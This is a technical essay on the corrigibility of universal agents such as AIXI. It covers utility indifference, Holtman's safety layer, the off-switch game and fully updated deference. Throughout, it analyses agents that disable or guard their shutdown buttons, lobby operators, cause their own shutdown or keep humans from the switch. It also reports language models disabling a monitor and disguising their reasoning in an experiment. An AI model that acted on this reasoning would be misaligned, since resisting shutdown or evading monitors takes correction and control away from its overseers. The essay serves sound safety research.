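A reward correction can make AIXI indifferent to a signal that replaces its goal with the goal of standing still, provided the signal changes nothing else in the world. The method, called utility indifference, adds reward to make up for what the agent loses when someone presses the button. It gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. For AIXI, the "button" can only be a pattern in its percepts, regardless of what caused that pattern.

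### Paying the agent for what it loses

Take the earlier agent that earns 0.8 per step with a discount factor of 0.9, and that gains by spending a step on disabling its button once the probability q of a shutdown at the next step is above 1/9. As a discounted sum, without the factor (1 − γ), its expected future reward is 8 if it continues and 0 if someone stops it. If it receives a correction of 8 at the moment it stops, the value of working is

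0.8 + 0.9 × [(1 − q) × 8 + q × (0 + 8)] = 8.

The agent's expected reward no longer depends on q, the probability of a press. Disabling the button gives 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is 0.8 less than leaving it alone. Spending a step on provoking the operators also gives 7.2, so the agent does neither. Nobody has to supply the 8 as actual reward, because it is only a number in the agent's calculation.

The correction has to be exact. With a correction of 5 the agent would still prefer to continue, and with 10 it would prefer to be stopped. The right amount also changes over time. If the agent finds a better job and now expects 12, a fixed correction of 8 leaves it 4 short, and it has a reason to resist again. The agent therefore has to compute the correction itself when the button is pressed. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) develops this idea.

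The method goes back at least to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which imagines a guard ready to blow up an AI if it turns on people. A clever AI would first take control of the detonator. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would skip that step, because a plan without it is simpler. Armstrong's proof covers any chance event with two outcomes. For worlds that share the same history up to the event, the correction shifts the utility of one outcome until both have the same expected utility. The agent's earlier decisions then don't depend on the event's probability. Armstrong recommended using a quantum measurement as the event, partly because an agent that became certain of the outcome would have to divide zero by zero to compute the correction.

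Soares and colleagues adapted the method to a shutdown button. Their correction depends on the agent's first action, a:

correction(a) = (expected normal utility if nobody presses, given a) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody presses, given a).

The first term makes up for the lost work, and the second cancels anything the agent would gain from shutting down. In the example they are 8 and 0.

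### The correction in AIXI's value function

Armstrong wrote the correction into AIXI's value function in a short forum post of 4 May 2016, the same day as a companion post, Armstrong's *Double Corrigibility* (2016). (Both use "corrigibility" for what other authors call utility indifference. A MIRI researcher objected in a comment on *Double Corrigibility* that the word stands for the whole problem, and indifference for one attempt at it.)

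AIXI normally has one reward, which arrives in its percepts. The AIXI post instead gives the agent several reward functions, each of which turns an observation o into a number between 0 and 1. A fixed rule f switches between them: if the agent has reward function r and observes o, its next reward function is f(r, o). A policy π then has two values after a history h:

V(π, h, r) = Σ_a π(a | h) Σ_o ξ(o | h, a) × [r(o) + γ V(π, hao, r)]

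W(π, h, r) = Σ_a π(a | h) Σ_o ξ(o | h, a) × [r(o) + γ W(π, hao, f(r, o))].

Here hao is the history h with one more action and observation. V evaluates the whole future with the present reward function, while W uses whichever one the agent will have at each step. W is the reward the agent will actually collect, but an agent that maximises W cares which observations arrive, because some of them switch it to a reward function that gives higher rewards. An agent that maximises V has no such motive, but its forecast is wrong because it leaves out the switch.

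Compensating rewards remove the inconsistency. When an observation changes r to r′, the agent receives the value it could still expect under r minus the value it can expect under r′. If r is worth 8 and r′ is worth 0, the agent receives 8. If r′ instead gives a reward of 1 per step for standing still and is worth 10, the compensation is −2. In both cases the total after the switch is 8, so the real forecast again agrees with V. In the second case, the agent still chooses to stand still after the switch, because the compensation is already fixed and only r′ is left to maximise.

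The correction can make AIXI indifferent to a button that changes its reward function, but not to one that cuts its power. The post doesn't discuss this limit, but it follows from the formula. The compensation uses the value of r after the history that contains the press. If a press also cuts the power, no further reward can arrive under any reward function, so r is worth 0 from then on and the compensation is 0. AIXI then has the same reason to disable the button as before. To get the 8, the designers need a button that leaves the power on and gives AIXI the goal of standing still.

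### Changing the estimates instead of the button

The post then replaces AIXI's uncomputable mixture ξ with estimators that the agent's own actions can change. This gives the agent a new incentive to manipulate its expectations, because the compensation depends on what it expects at the moment of the switch.

In the post's example, the agent's actions have no effect on the world. At the first step, the agent can keep its original estimator or replace it with another. At the second step, an observation switches its reward function. The original estimator predicts a reward of 1 under the old function and 0 under the new one, so the compensation is 1. The replacement predicts 0 under both, so the compensation is 0. The agent is indifferent to the switch, but it now prefers to keep the original estimator because doing so brings more compensation.

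Armstrong's remedy is a second layer of compensation. It cancels all the compensation the agent expects to receive later and replaces it with the amounts its present estimator would have calculated, so the agent gains no extra reward by changing estimators. *Double indifference is better indifference*, a later post that explains the idea in words, adds that the second layer is unnecessary if the expected value of later estimators' estimates, calculated under the current estimator, equals the current estimate. Exact AIXI doesn't need the second layer because it always uses ξ, and none of its actions can change that.

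The AIXI post warns that its arguments still need checking. It finds that the compensations stay bounded if γ is below 0.5, but it doesn't prove that they add up to a finite amount in general. An agent with γ below 0.5 gives more than half its total weight to the next reward, so the result doesn't cover agents that plan far ahead. A full treatment would also need a theory of how estimators estimate other estimators, which the post leaves to later work.

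### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues found that their own correction can give an agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose an agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so "expected utility if nobody presses" would be 10, and the correction would give the agent that amount after tails too. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after any disappointing outcome, so that people would press the button.

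AIXI's version avoids this trick. After tails and a press, the old reward function is worth 0, so the formula gives a compensation of 0 and the arm gains nothing.

A discussion under *Double indifference is better indifference* describes another solution. Pressing the button starts a random process that nearly always changes the agent but has a tiny chance of failing. The correction is the agent's expected utility if someone pressed the button and the process failed. After tails, this correction is also 0. This version can also handle a power cut, because the power stays on when the process fails.

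The reward correction makes the agent take bad bets, because the agent plans as if the process for changing it will always fail. It will therefore bet at any odds that it will never be changed. Suppose a successful change is 90% likely, and the agent can take a bet that gains it 0.1 if it is never changed and loses it 5 if it is. The agent takes this bet, which loses about 4.5 on average.

### Holtman's safety layer

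The agent that Soares and colleagues describe won't give up anything to keep its shutdown behaviour working, because the correction compensates it for any damage. If an action makes a shutdown go worse, the second term of the correction falls. That term is subtracted, so the correction rises by the same amount.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, first circulated in 2019, attributes part of this result to the way the model treats the agent. In that model, as in AIXI's, the reward function lies outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman makes the reward function part of the world state. When someone presses the button, the agent gets a correction equal to

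The reward correction is the value of this world to an intact agent with the normal goal minus its value to an intact agent with the shutdown goal.

The word "intact" makes the difference. Suppose normal work is worth 8 and a proper shutdown, in which a vehicle brakes and parks, is worth 2. The correction is 6, for a total of 8. If the agent has rewritten its shutdown code so that it won't brake, the shutdown earns 0, but an intact agent could still have earned 2. The correction stays at 6 and the total falls to 6, so the agent has a reason to leave the code alone. If the brakes themselves fail, however, an intact agent couldn't earn the 2 either. The correction rises to 8 and the agent loses nothing. It protects its code but not its brakes. (The figures are invented, but the result follows from Holtman's formula.)

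Holtman tested the design in a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps. Petrol cars earn 2 each until people press a button and −2 afterwards, while electric cars earn 1 both before and after. The agent can spend a tenth of a step's production on lobbying for an earlier or later press. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of step 6. Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay, and with enough influence it put off the press for the whole run. Changing the reward for electric cars after the press stopped the lobbying only when that reward was exactly 2; at 2.5, the agent lobbied for an earlier press. With the correction, it never lobbied at any of the five levels of influence tested.

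The brakes problem also appeared in a run where an outside process was going to disable the production of electric cars. The agent could prevent this by giving up a single car, but the corrected agent didn't. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 whenever the world no longer allows a minimally successful shutdown, and the agent then gave up the car. The penalty also stopped it from building a second petrol-car line that nobody could switch off. It wouldn't stop the agent from building such a line for petrol engines alone, because only finished cars count towards the shutdown goal. Holtman expects advanced agents to keep control of such lines for their own convenience, but doesn't prove it.

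Indifference is also easy to disrupt. The agent left the button alone when tampering with it reduced that step's output by 1%, but pressed or disabled it when tampering raised output by 1%. When a visitor offered six petrol cars for removing the correction, the agent accepted. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function increased the offer needed to about 5,006 cars, but such a penalty could lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to guarding against meteorites.

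### Does the safety layer apply to AIXI?

Holtman presents the layer as one for "arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents", which seems to include AIXI. A critic on an online forum read the claim literally and doubted it. The critic argued that if it were true, one could combine AIXI with any utility function and be sure that it would do useful work without resisting deactivation, which would be a breakthrough.

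In reply, Holtman denied promising an absolute guarantee. The layer is meant to lower the risk under stated conditions, and it may be weaker in AIXI, which can make prediction errors that the agent in the proofs can't because that agent knows its world perfectly. The paper extends the result to learning agents whose estimates are consistent enough. The result also requires that nothing in the world forces the agent to lose its reward function, and that the world doesn't react to which reward function the agent contains.

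The definitions suggest that the correction itself carries over to AIXI, but that Holtman's main advance does not. The correction carries over because AIXI can compute the value of a history under two reward functions, and its indifference depends only on its beliefs, even if they are false. Holtman's advance does not because AIXI has no hypotheses about the machine that runs it, so it can't foresee that an action will damage its own reward function.

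### What does a 1 in the percepts mean?

The same critic raised a deeper problem, which is that all these corrections depend on a button press, and AIXI never observes the press itself. Suppose its percepts include an extra digit that is 0 until someone presses the button and 1 afterwards. The universal prior contains programs in which a person's decision sets the digit to 1, and programs in which a rock falls on the button. Both kinds of program can predict the same percepts. If the rock program is ten bits shorter, it starts with 1,024 times the weight and keeps that advantage for as long as the predictions agree.

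More evidence can help with part of the problem. If a camera showed the rock, for example, the weights would shift. But evidence only helps AIXI judge which program is more likely, not which kind of program the designers had in mind when they installed the button, and AIXI's definition has no place to specify that. The designers can't simply restrict the correction to "worlds where a human pressed", because an environment is a program whose internal variables carry no labels, and a program may predict the percepts perfectly without any part that corresponds to a human. The same ambiguity arises with the operator who types in a 1 for a tidy warehouse. It applies even to the cleanest possible signal, and the critic expected real systems to be much messier.

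The correction can make AIXI indifferent to the digit, but not to whether people want it to stop. If the digit turns to 1 by accident, AIXI stops even though nobody pressed the button. If people press the button but a broken cable keeps the digit at 0, AIXI keeps pursuing its old goal and the correction is never applied. As with the receiver in the warehouse doorway, AIXI has no reason to avoid damaging a cable that is in its way.

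Holtman accepted the first error on purpose. He wanted any press to stop the agent, whatever the cause, because he didn't trust a learned system to tell people from rocks in every emergency. A stray rock could then stop the agent and cause some inconvenience. He added that engineers already connect stop signals reliably to existing AI systems, and that they can test an agent in a factory and keep the agent and its surroundings unchanged afterwards. The critic answered that people might not survive testing a very advanced agent, and that nobody can keep the world from changing.

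The reply deals well with false alarms but not, by itself, with presses that never reach the agent. A design in Holtman's paper helps by having a control centre keep sending signed messages that permit the agent to continue. The agent treats their absence as a press, so a cut cable stops it. Counterfeit messages remain a danger, but making them would require breaking the encryption or stealing the key. The design makes the signal much safer, but the agent still responds to the signal rather than to what people mean by it. That may be enough for an off switch, but not for an agent that is supposed to notice that people want it to stop when no signal has changed.

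### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* proposes an alternative to compensation. It first lets the agent refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown, without penalty, so the agent has no reason to put effort into preventing the request. The method then replaces the agent's goal with maximising only its immediate reward. Before carrying out each action, the agent receives a reward equal to the value it predicts the action would have if it refused all updates, plus a small bonus δ if it actually accepts them.

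Suppose a robot's direct route is worth 8 if nothing stops it, but a shutdown request comes half the time. A detour past a button that blocks such requests is worth 7.2. With δ = 0.1, the transformed rewards are as follows.

| Route | Updates | Value under the original goal | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct | refuse | 8 | 8 |
| direct | accept | 4 | 8.1 |
| detour | refuse | 7.2 | 7.2 |
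| detour | accept | 7.2 | 7.3 |

The robot takes the direct route and accepts the shutdown if it comes. It also has no reason to trigger a shutdown, because the bonus is the same whether or not a request arrives. The paper proves that this works for every goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself, and that the agent performs as well as before until the first request. An extension penalises actions that create other agents which would resist correction, but it assumes that the designers already know which actions those are.

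The proof of equal performance also assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions, not to its goal. AIXI's candidate environments meet this condition because they receive only actions. But the designers still have to define an authorised request, which for AIXI again means a pattern in its percepts. They must also ensure that tampering with the channel lowers the agent's score at least slightly, because otherwise an action that breaks the channel scores the same as one that leaves it intact. If breaking it saves a step, that action scores higher. The paper also acknowledges that an agent may prevent a shutdown as a side effect of another action.

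The method also covers only shutdowns that the agent could have refused. If someone pulls the plug, refusing makes no difference, so the predicted value of leaving the plug unguarded is low and the agent guards it. This is the paper's intended result for unauthorised channels. In one of its gridworlds, the agent is meant to disable the unauthorised shutdown tile and accept the authorised one. The transformed goal usually produced that behaviour, which standard training almost never did.

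In a further experiment, three language models received a description of the transformed goal in a prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With the ordinary goal and permission to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated on 92% of the tasks, because the transformation leaves the original goal unchanged.

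## Would a universal Bayesian agent defer to a human who can switch it off?

AIXI has little reason to defer, because a human's decision to stop it gives AIXI no information about what its goal should be. An agent that has to infer its goal from human behaviour can have a strong reason to defer, but that reason weakens as the agent learns, and it depends on assumptions about people that a universal prior doesn't include.

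### The off-switch game

A reward correction compensates an agent for being stopped. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, instead make the agent unsure of its goal. A robot tries to maximise a human's utility, which measures how much she values an outcome. She knows the utility U of the action the robot has in mind, and the robot doesn't. The robot has three options:

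- act at once and bypass the off switch, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- defer, which means announcing the action and letting the human either permit it, for U, or switch the robot off, for 0.

A rational human permits the action if U is positive and stops the robot if U is negative. Deferring therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its expectation can't be less than E[U] or less than 0 either:

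E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The right-hand side is the value of the better option between acting and stopping, so deferring is never worse than either. It is strictly better if the robot assigns nonzero probability to both positive and negative values of U.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off has a value of 0. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The robot defers only because the human knows whether the action would do harm and the robot does not.

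The result requires the human's decision to be related to U. If she permitted actions at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning, which might also turn the robot off regardless of whether its plan is good.

### When the human makes mistakes

If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring in the example is worth

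0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than the 2 from acting as long as e is below 0.4. If the robot is 99% sure that U is +10, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10e, so the robot stops deferring once the error rate exceeds 1%. In both cases the robot defers only if the human is wrong less often than the robot would be by simply acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

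That rule holds because the gain and the loss are the same size. Suppose instead that U is +10 with probability 0.99 and −500 otherwise. Acting is then worth 4.9, and deferring to a human who errs with probability e is worth 9.9 − 14.9e, so the robot defers as long as the human errs less than about 34% of the time. A robot that is 99% sure its plan is good can therefore still have reason to defer, provided it accounts for how bad the unlikely outcome would be.

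Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the robot's decision to five numbers. Let p be the probability that the action is beneficial, G its average benefit if so, and L its average harm otherwise. Let s be the probability that the human wrongly stops a beneficial action, and m the probability that she wrongly permits a harmful one. Acting is better than deferring when

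p × s × G > (1 − p) × (1 − m) × L.

The left side is the benefit she would wrongly block, and the right side is the harm she would rightly prevent. (The condition printed in the paper contains a slip, and this version follows from the expected values in its proof.)

This characterisation assumes that errors don't depend on the size of the benefit or harm, although Wängberg and colleagues present it as complete for any beliefs and any kind of human error. Suppose half of all beneficial actions are worth 1 and half are worth 19, and the human wrongly stops 20% of the small ones and none of the large ones. Her average error rate is 10% and the average benefit is 10, so the formula predicts a loss of 1 per beneficial action. The true loss is 0.1. People who make mistakes mainly when little is at stake therefore deserve more deference than the five numbers imply.

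Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that Wängberg's team represents an erring human as someone who minimises her own utility. This is a harmless way to represent mistakes when she has only two options. Their more serious objection is that the robot in that model never learns the human's preferences. In their own version, the human first reveals some preferences and the robot estimates her utility from them. They prove that, with a fallible human, the robot stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility instead of relying on a single best estimate.

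Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most useful to the human when its uncertainty matches the evidence. A robot that is less certain than it should be defers more but achieves less, so designers can't simply add uncertainty until the robot always asks. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### What AIXI could learn from being stopped

AIXI is uncertain too, but about its environment. Its goal is fixed, since it maximises the reward in its percepts. "The Off-Switch Game" doesn't apply its result to AIXI, so the argument here combines that result with AIXI's definition.

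Let U be the future reward AIXI would receive if it acted. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a permanent shutdown is worth 0, U can't be negative. Then max(U, 0), the most AIXI could get by deferring, equals U, so deferring can't be better than acting. It is worse if there is any chance that the human stops an action that would have earned reward. A loss to the human matters to AIXI only if it also lowers AIXI's reward.

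AIXI may still defer to a temporary stop if the human knows something about its future reward. Suppose a robot can cross a bridge, which is worth 0.9 if the bridge holds and 0 if it collapses, or stay put, which is worth 0.4. The robot assigns probability 0.8 to the bridge holding, and an operator who has inspected the bridge knows whether it will. Crossing without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Asking the operator and obeying her has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, so the robot asks.

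Now suppose the operator also forbids half of the safe crossings because the vibration would damage nearby houses, which don't affect the robot's reward. Asking is now worth only 0.60, so the robot crosses without asking. AIXI will take advice about how to get reward, but it has reason to avoid the operator when she is protecting something else. Its incentive to take control of its reward source makes this worse, because any human who could prevent that would threaten its reward.

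### Hiding the reward

The obvious change is to stop treating the reward signal as the goal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes an agent that uses the signal as evidence about an unknown utility function. To remove the incentive to manipulate the signal, the paper also constrains the agent's actions with a condition defined in terms of the agent's own beliefs.

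The mathematics of AIXI can accommodate other goals. Wyeth and Hutter extend it from rewards to any continuous utility function of the history and prove that an optimal policy exists. A hidden goal fits into this framework, because for each history the agent can calculate the expected utility given everything the history contains. In the off-switch game with a rational human, the calculation gives these values:

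| History | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| The robot acts without asking | 2 |
| It asks, the human permits the action, and it acts | 10 |
| It asks, the human refuses, and it stops | 0 |

Asking leads to the second history with probability 0.6 and to the third otherwise, so it is worth 6, as before. The post *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* notes that a similar transformation preserves expected utility, but that an agent can learn to do well only under certain assumptions about the hidden reward.

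Those assumptions matter because a universal prior over environments assigns probabilities only to percepts. The 10 in the table depends on the further belief that people permit what is good for them. Under one hypothesis, the human permits an action exactly when it is worth +10 to her, and under another, exactly when it is worth −10. Both predict that she will permit 60% of actions, so her answer doesn't change their relative weights.

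If the agent gives weight q to the first hypothesis, acting is worth 2(2q − 1) and deferring is worth 6(2q − 1). The agent defers if q is above ½. If q is below ½, it would rather switch itself off, and if it could, it would listen to her answer and do the opposite. No source contains this example, but it shows that the agent can't learn from her answers alone how to interpret them. A preference for short programs doesn't help much, since "maximises" and "minimises" take about the same number of bits to write. The designers have to supply q, which the original game in effect sets to 1.

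### Does the agent stop deferring once it has learned?

Suppose the designers get this right, and the robot does the same kind of job every day. It begins 60% sure that the job is worth +10 to the human rather than −10, and it knows that each of her answers has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. On the first day deferring is worth 5 and acting is worth 2, so it asks. She says yes, which makes the robot about 93% sure. Acting is now worth 8.6 and deferring 8.3, so the next day it has no reason to ask.

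If it asks anyway and hears another yes, it becomes more than 99% sure that the job is good for her. If she then reaches for the switch on the third day, the robot takes this into account and is still 93% sure. By its calculation she is probably making a mistake, so it does better to keep her away from the switch.

Writers on AI safety call this the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers because the human knows more about her preferences, and each answer she gives reduces that advantage. If designers made her behaviour uninformative to preserve the advantage, her refusals would be uninformative too, and the robot would have no reason to heed them.

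The robot may have reason to disable its switch before it has learned much about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information about U in their game. If there are others, they write, the robot may disable its switch, learn from those, and then decide. In the 60% example with a 10% error rate, deferring has an expected utility of 5. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch and study the human, which would lower its utility by 0.5 but reduce its own error rate to 2%. This plan would have an expected utility of 6 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 5.3, so the robot would disable the switch at the start, while it was still quite uncertain.

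A universal prior probably speeds this up. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the theorem that a Bayesian mixture converges rapidly to the true environment if its class contains a good model. If human behaviour is computable even when people are reasoning about AIXI, it falls within the class. AIXI then learns to predict what people will do, so they have less information to give it. A second AIXI would fall outside the class, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) leaves open how two AIXIs would learn to play against each other.

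One participant in the Alignment Forum discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* doesn't regard this as a failure, and argues that an agent with the right distribution over utility functions would be fine even if it prevented people from shutting it down, because it would be "aligned but not corrigible". This position is consistent, since the robot in the example that ignores the third answer does better on average than one that obeys it. But the conclusion depends on the agent's prior and its model of human error, and people want an off switch mainly in case one of these is wrong.

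### Would a universal prior correct the designers' mistakes?

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines the effects of errors in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game. In its first example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot believes the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ.

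The faulty robot values the risky option at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risk whatever the human recommends. In half of those cases, or 5% of the time overall, θ is 1 and the result is −50. This contributes −2.5 to the average, and the other outcomes can't make up for it because none exceeds 2.

Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because shutdown is worth 0 and the faulty robot still expects at least 2. Hard-wiring the robot to obey the instruction helps, because the human can then recommend the safe option and shut down any robot that takes the other one, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where the instruction isn't available, it takes that route.

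The deference theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's utility are correct. Carey says that a robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible value functions is intractable. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it could still do this reasoning. Would a universal prior over reward functions solve the problem?

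It would solve the sign error. Suppose the robot gives just 1% of its weight to the correct function, 2 − 52θ, and 99% to the faulty one. It has taken the risky option, and the human tells it to shut down. Assume that she gives the wrong order 0.5% of the time. If the faulty function were right, continuing would always be good for her, so she would order a shutdown only by mistake. If the correct one is right, she orders a shutdown about half the time. The order therefore multiplies the odds on the correct function by 100, which brings its weight to about 50%. Continuing now has an expected value of about −11, and the robot shuts down. (Carey doesn't consider this case, and the figures follow from the rules of the example.)

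A broad prior over reward functions can't correct an error in the rule that connects behaviour to reward. If the programmers reverse the sign in that rule, the robot assumes that people order a shutdown when continuing would be good for them, and so misjudges how well the order supports each reward function in its prior. The designers could include both versions of the rule as hypotheses, but as with the human who permits either good or bad actions, the robot might never learn from observation which one is correct.

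Carey also describes a robot whose software records two different actions, a better one and a worse one, as the same action. The robot sees the human choose this one action every time, concludes that it predicts her perfectly, and then always performs the worse of the two. If the better action is shutting down, the robot ignores shutdown instructions forever. No prior can fix this, because the robot's history doesn't show which of the two actions was taken.

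Another problem is that AIXI generally doesn't learn the value of actions it doesn't take, as Leike and Hutter point out. An agent with a dogmatic prior that predicts zero reward forever after asking a human would never ask, so it would never find out that the prediction was wrong.

Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little of the system as possible. It could be a small module, simple enough to verify, that overrides the robot's actions even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. The robot should also have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. This resembles Orseau and Armstrong's override but adds the incentive to keep the module, which their agent lacks.

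### Deferring and learning are different

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, by the philosopher Sven Neth (2025), questions the game's assumptions even for robots without programming errors. The argument for deference resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that real AI agents may meet neither condition.

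Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst case, and agents that follow them may refuse free information because it might mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, and a physical machine can malfunction. An agent that takes the possibility of malfunction seriously can have good reason not to learn.

This first objection has little force against AIXI itself, which maximises expected utility and doesn't model its own updating as fallible, but it applies to any real approximation of AIXI. It may also apply to the pessimistic agent that Wyeth and Hutter examine, which judges each policy by its lowest expected value over a set of distributions. Suppose such an agent knows that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, but knows only that the human's error rate is between 0 and 0.5. At the worst rate, deferring is worth 6 − 5 = 1, while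 acting without asking is worth 2, so the agent acts. Pessimism can also lead an agent to hand over control, but only if the agent is pessimistic about its own actions as well as about the human.

Neth's second objection also applies to exact Bayesian agents. Neth uses an example by Stuart Russell, who co-created the game, in which Rob, a robot, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes that her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40. If Alice always answers correctly, deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. An error rate of this size is easy to imagine, since Alice might lie or deceive herself, or Rob might mishear her.

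With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7 to Rob. Hearing Alice's answer and then deciding for himself would be worth 40, because he would book the hotel whatever she said. Good's theorem is about the second arrangement, in which the agent is free to ignore what it has learned. An off switch removes that freedom, so the theorem gives Rob a reason to listen to Alice but not to let her stop him.

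Whether Rob defers therefore depends on his prior over Alice's preferences. Neth observes that this undermines the purpose of the game, which was to spare designers from specifying a correct reward function. A correct prior is presumably just as hard to specify.

Even if Rob defers in nearly all cases that matter, Neth argues, a single irreversible action could be catastrophic. He gives Russell's example of a plan that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange. The earlier calculation with a possible loss of 500 is somewhat reassuring, because an agent that knows how much people would hate an orange sky has a strong reason to ask first. The danger comes from an agent whose prior understates the size or probability of that loss. This is again a misspecification problem, which more computing power doesn't solve.

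### When the human and the robot see different things

In the original game the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI assistant knows whether the available program is the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the program has utility 0, and running it has the following utilities.

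| System | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy programs without asking and defers only about modern ones, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best they can achieve. The assistant should therefore bypass the human half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

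Part of the benefit is that being asked gives the human information. If the assistant asks only about modern programs, she knows that any program it asks about is modern. In a variant with three versions of the system, the assistant always defers when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the full number, it defers only half the time, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Informing the human better allows a division of labour with a higher payoff, in which the assistant asks her less often. Garber and colleagues show that limiting the assistant's information, or letting it send more messages, can also reduce deference.

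The paper proves that always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and that never deferring is optimal if the reverse holds. The model covers only a single decision, with a rational human and no penalty for asking, but the second case is worryingly close to that of a universal agent. Such an agent may have better sensors than its operators, and it draws every available conclusion from what it observes. The operators' remaining advantage is that they know their own preferences, and once the agent has inferred those too, the theorem no longer gives it a reason to ask.

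Another approach is to make deference a goal in its own right. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five goals and weights them so that the more important ones take precedence. The first goal gives the agent +1 for deferring and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off. The others are to preserve access to the switch, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and, with the lowest priority, do the task. In the one-step game, this agent always defers, regardless of who knows more or how often the human errs. Benavoli and colleagues similarly propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over other tasks.

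This secures deference by giving up the idea that made the off-switch game attractive, that a helpful agent would defer without being told to. It also only partly suits AIXI. AIXI's history shows whether it has deferred, because deferring is one of its own actions, but whether the switch still works depends on the hidden state of the world. As with the button digit, the designers could define a working switch only by a pattern in the agent's percepts, and the agent might be able to preserve that pattern without keeping the switch working.

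## Can a pessimistic universal agent be made to hand over control?

In theory, designers can make a universal agent hand over control in unfamiliar situations, but the theorems don't guarantee that it will do so whenever an operator asks. Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its forecast gets bad enough. It doesn't have to infer what people want, so learning their preferences doesn't remove its reason to hand over control. Two older designs, a pessimistic agent and an agent confined to a sealed room, use mentors in other ways.

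### How the Golden Handcuffs agent works

The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. It has AIXI's universal prior, except that the environments in the prior can also give a reward of −L, where L is a large number the designers choose. The agent can't rule out a reward of −L, because many environments fit its whole history and then switch to −L at the next step.

This makes the agent cautious about anything new. Suppose L is 100, a familiar job is worth 0.5, and a new job is worth 0.9 unless it leads to a reward of −100 forever, which has probability q. The new job is then worth 0.9 − 100.9q, so the agent keeps to the familiar one if q is above about 0.4%. If the worst outcome were a reward of 0 forever, the agent would accept a risk of up to 44%. (Golden handcuffs are benefits so good that an employee won't risk leaving.)

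The agent normally follows its optimising policy, which maximises expected reward under this prior. A mentor takes over if the best available plan has a value of −1 or less. If L is 100 and the agent expects a value of 0.8 as long as nothing goes wrong, the mentor takes over once the agent sees about a 1.8% chance that every plan ends in a reward of −100 forever. One dangerous action among several safe ones doesn't trigger a handover, because the optimising policy can avoid it.

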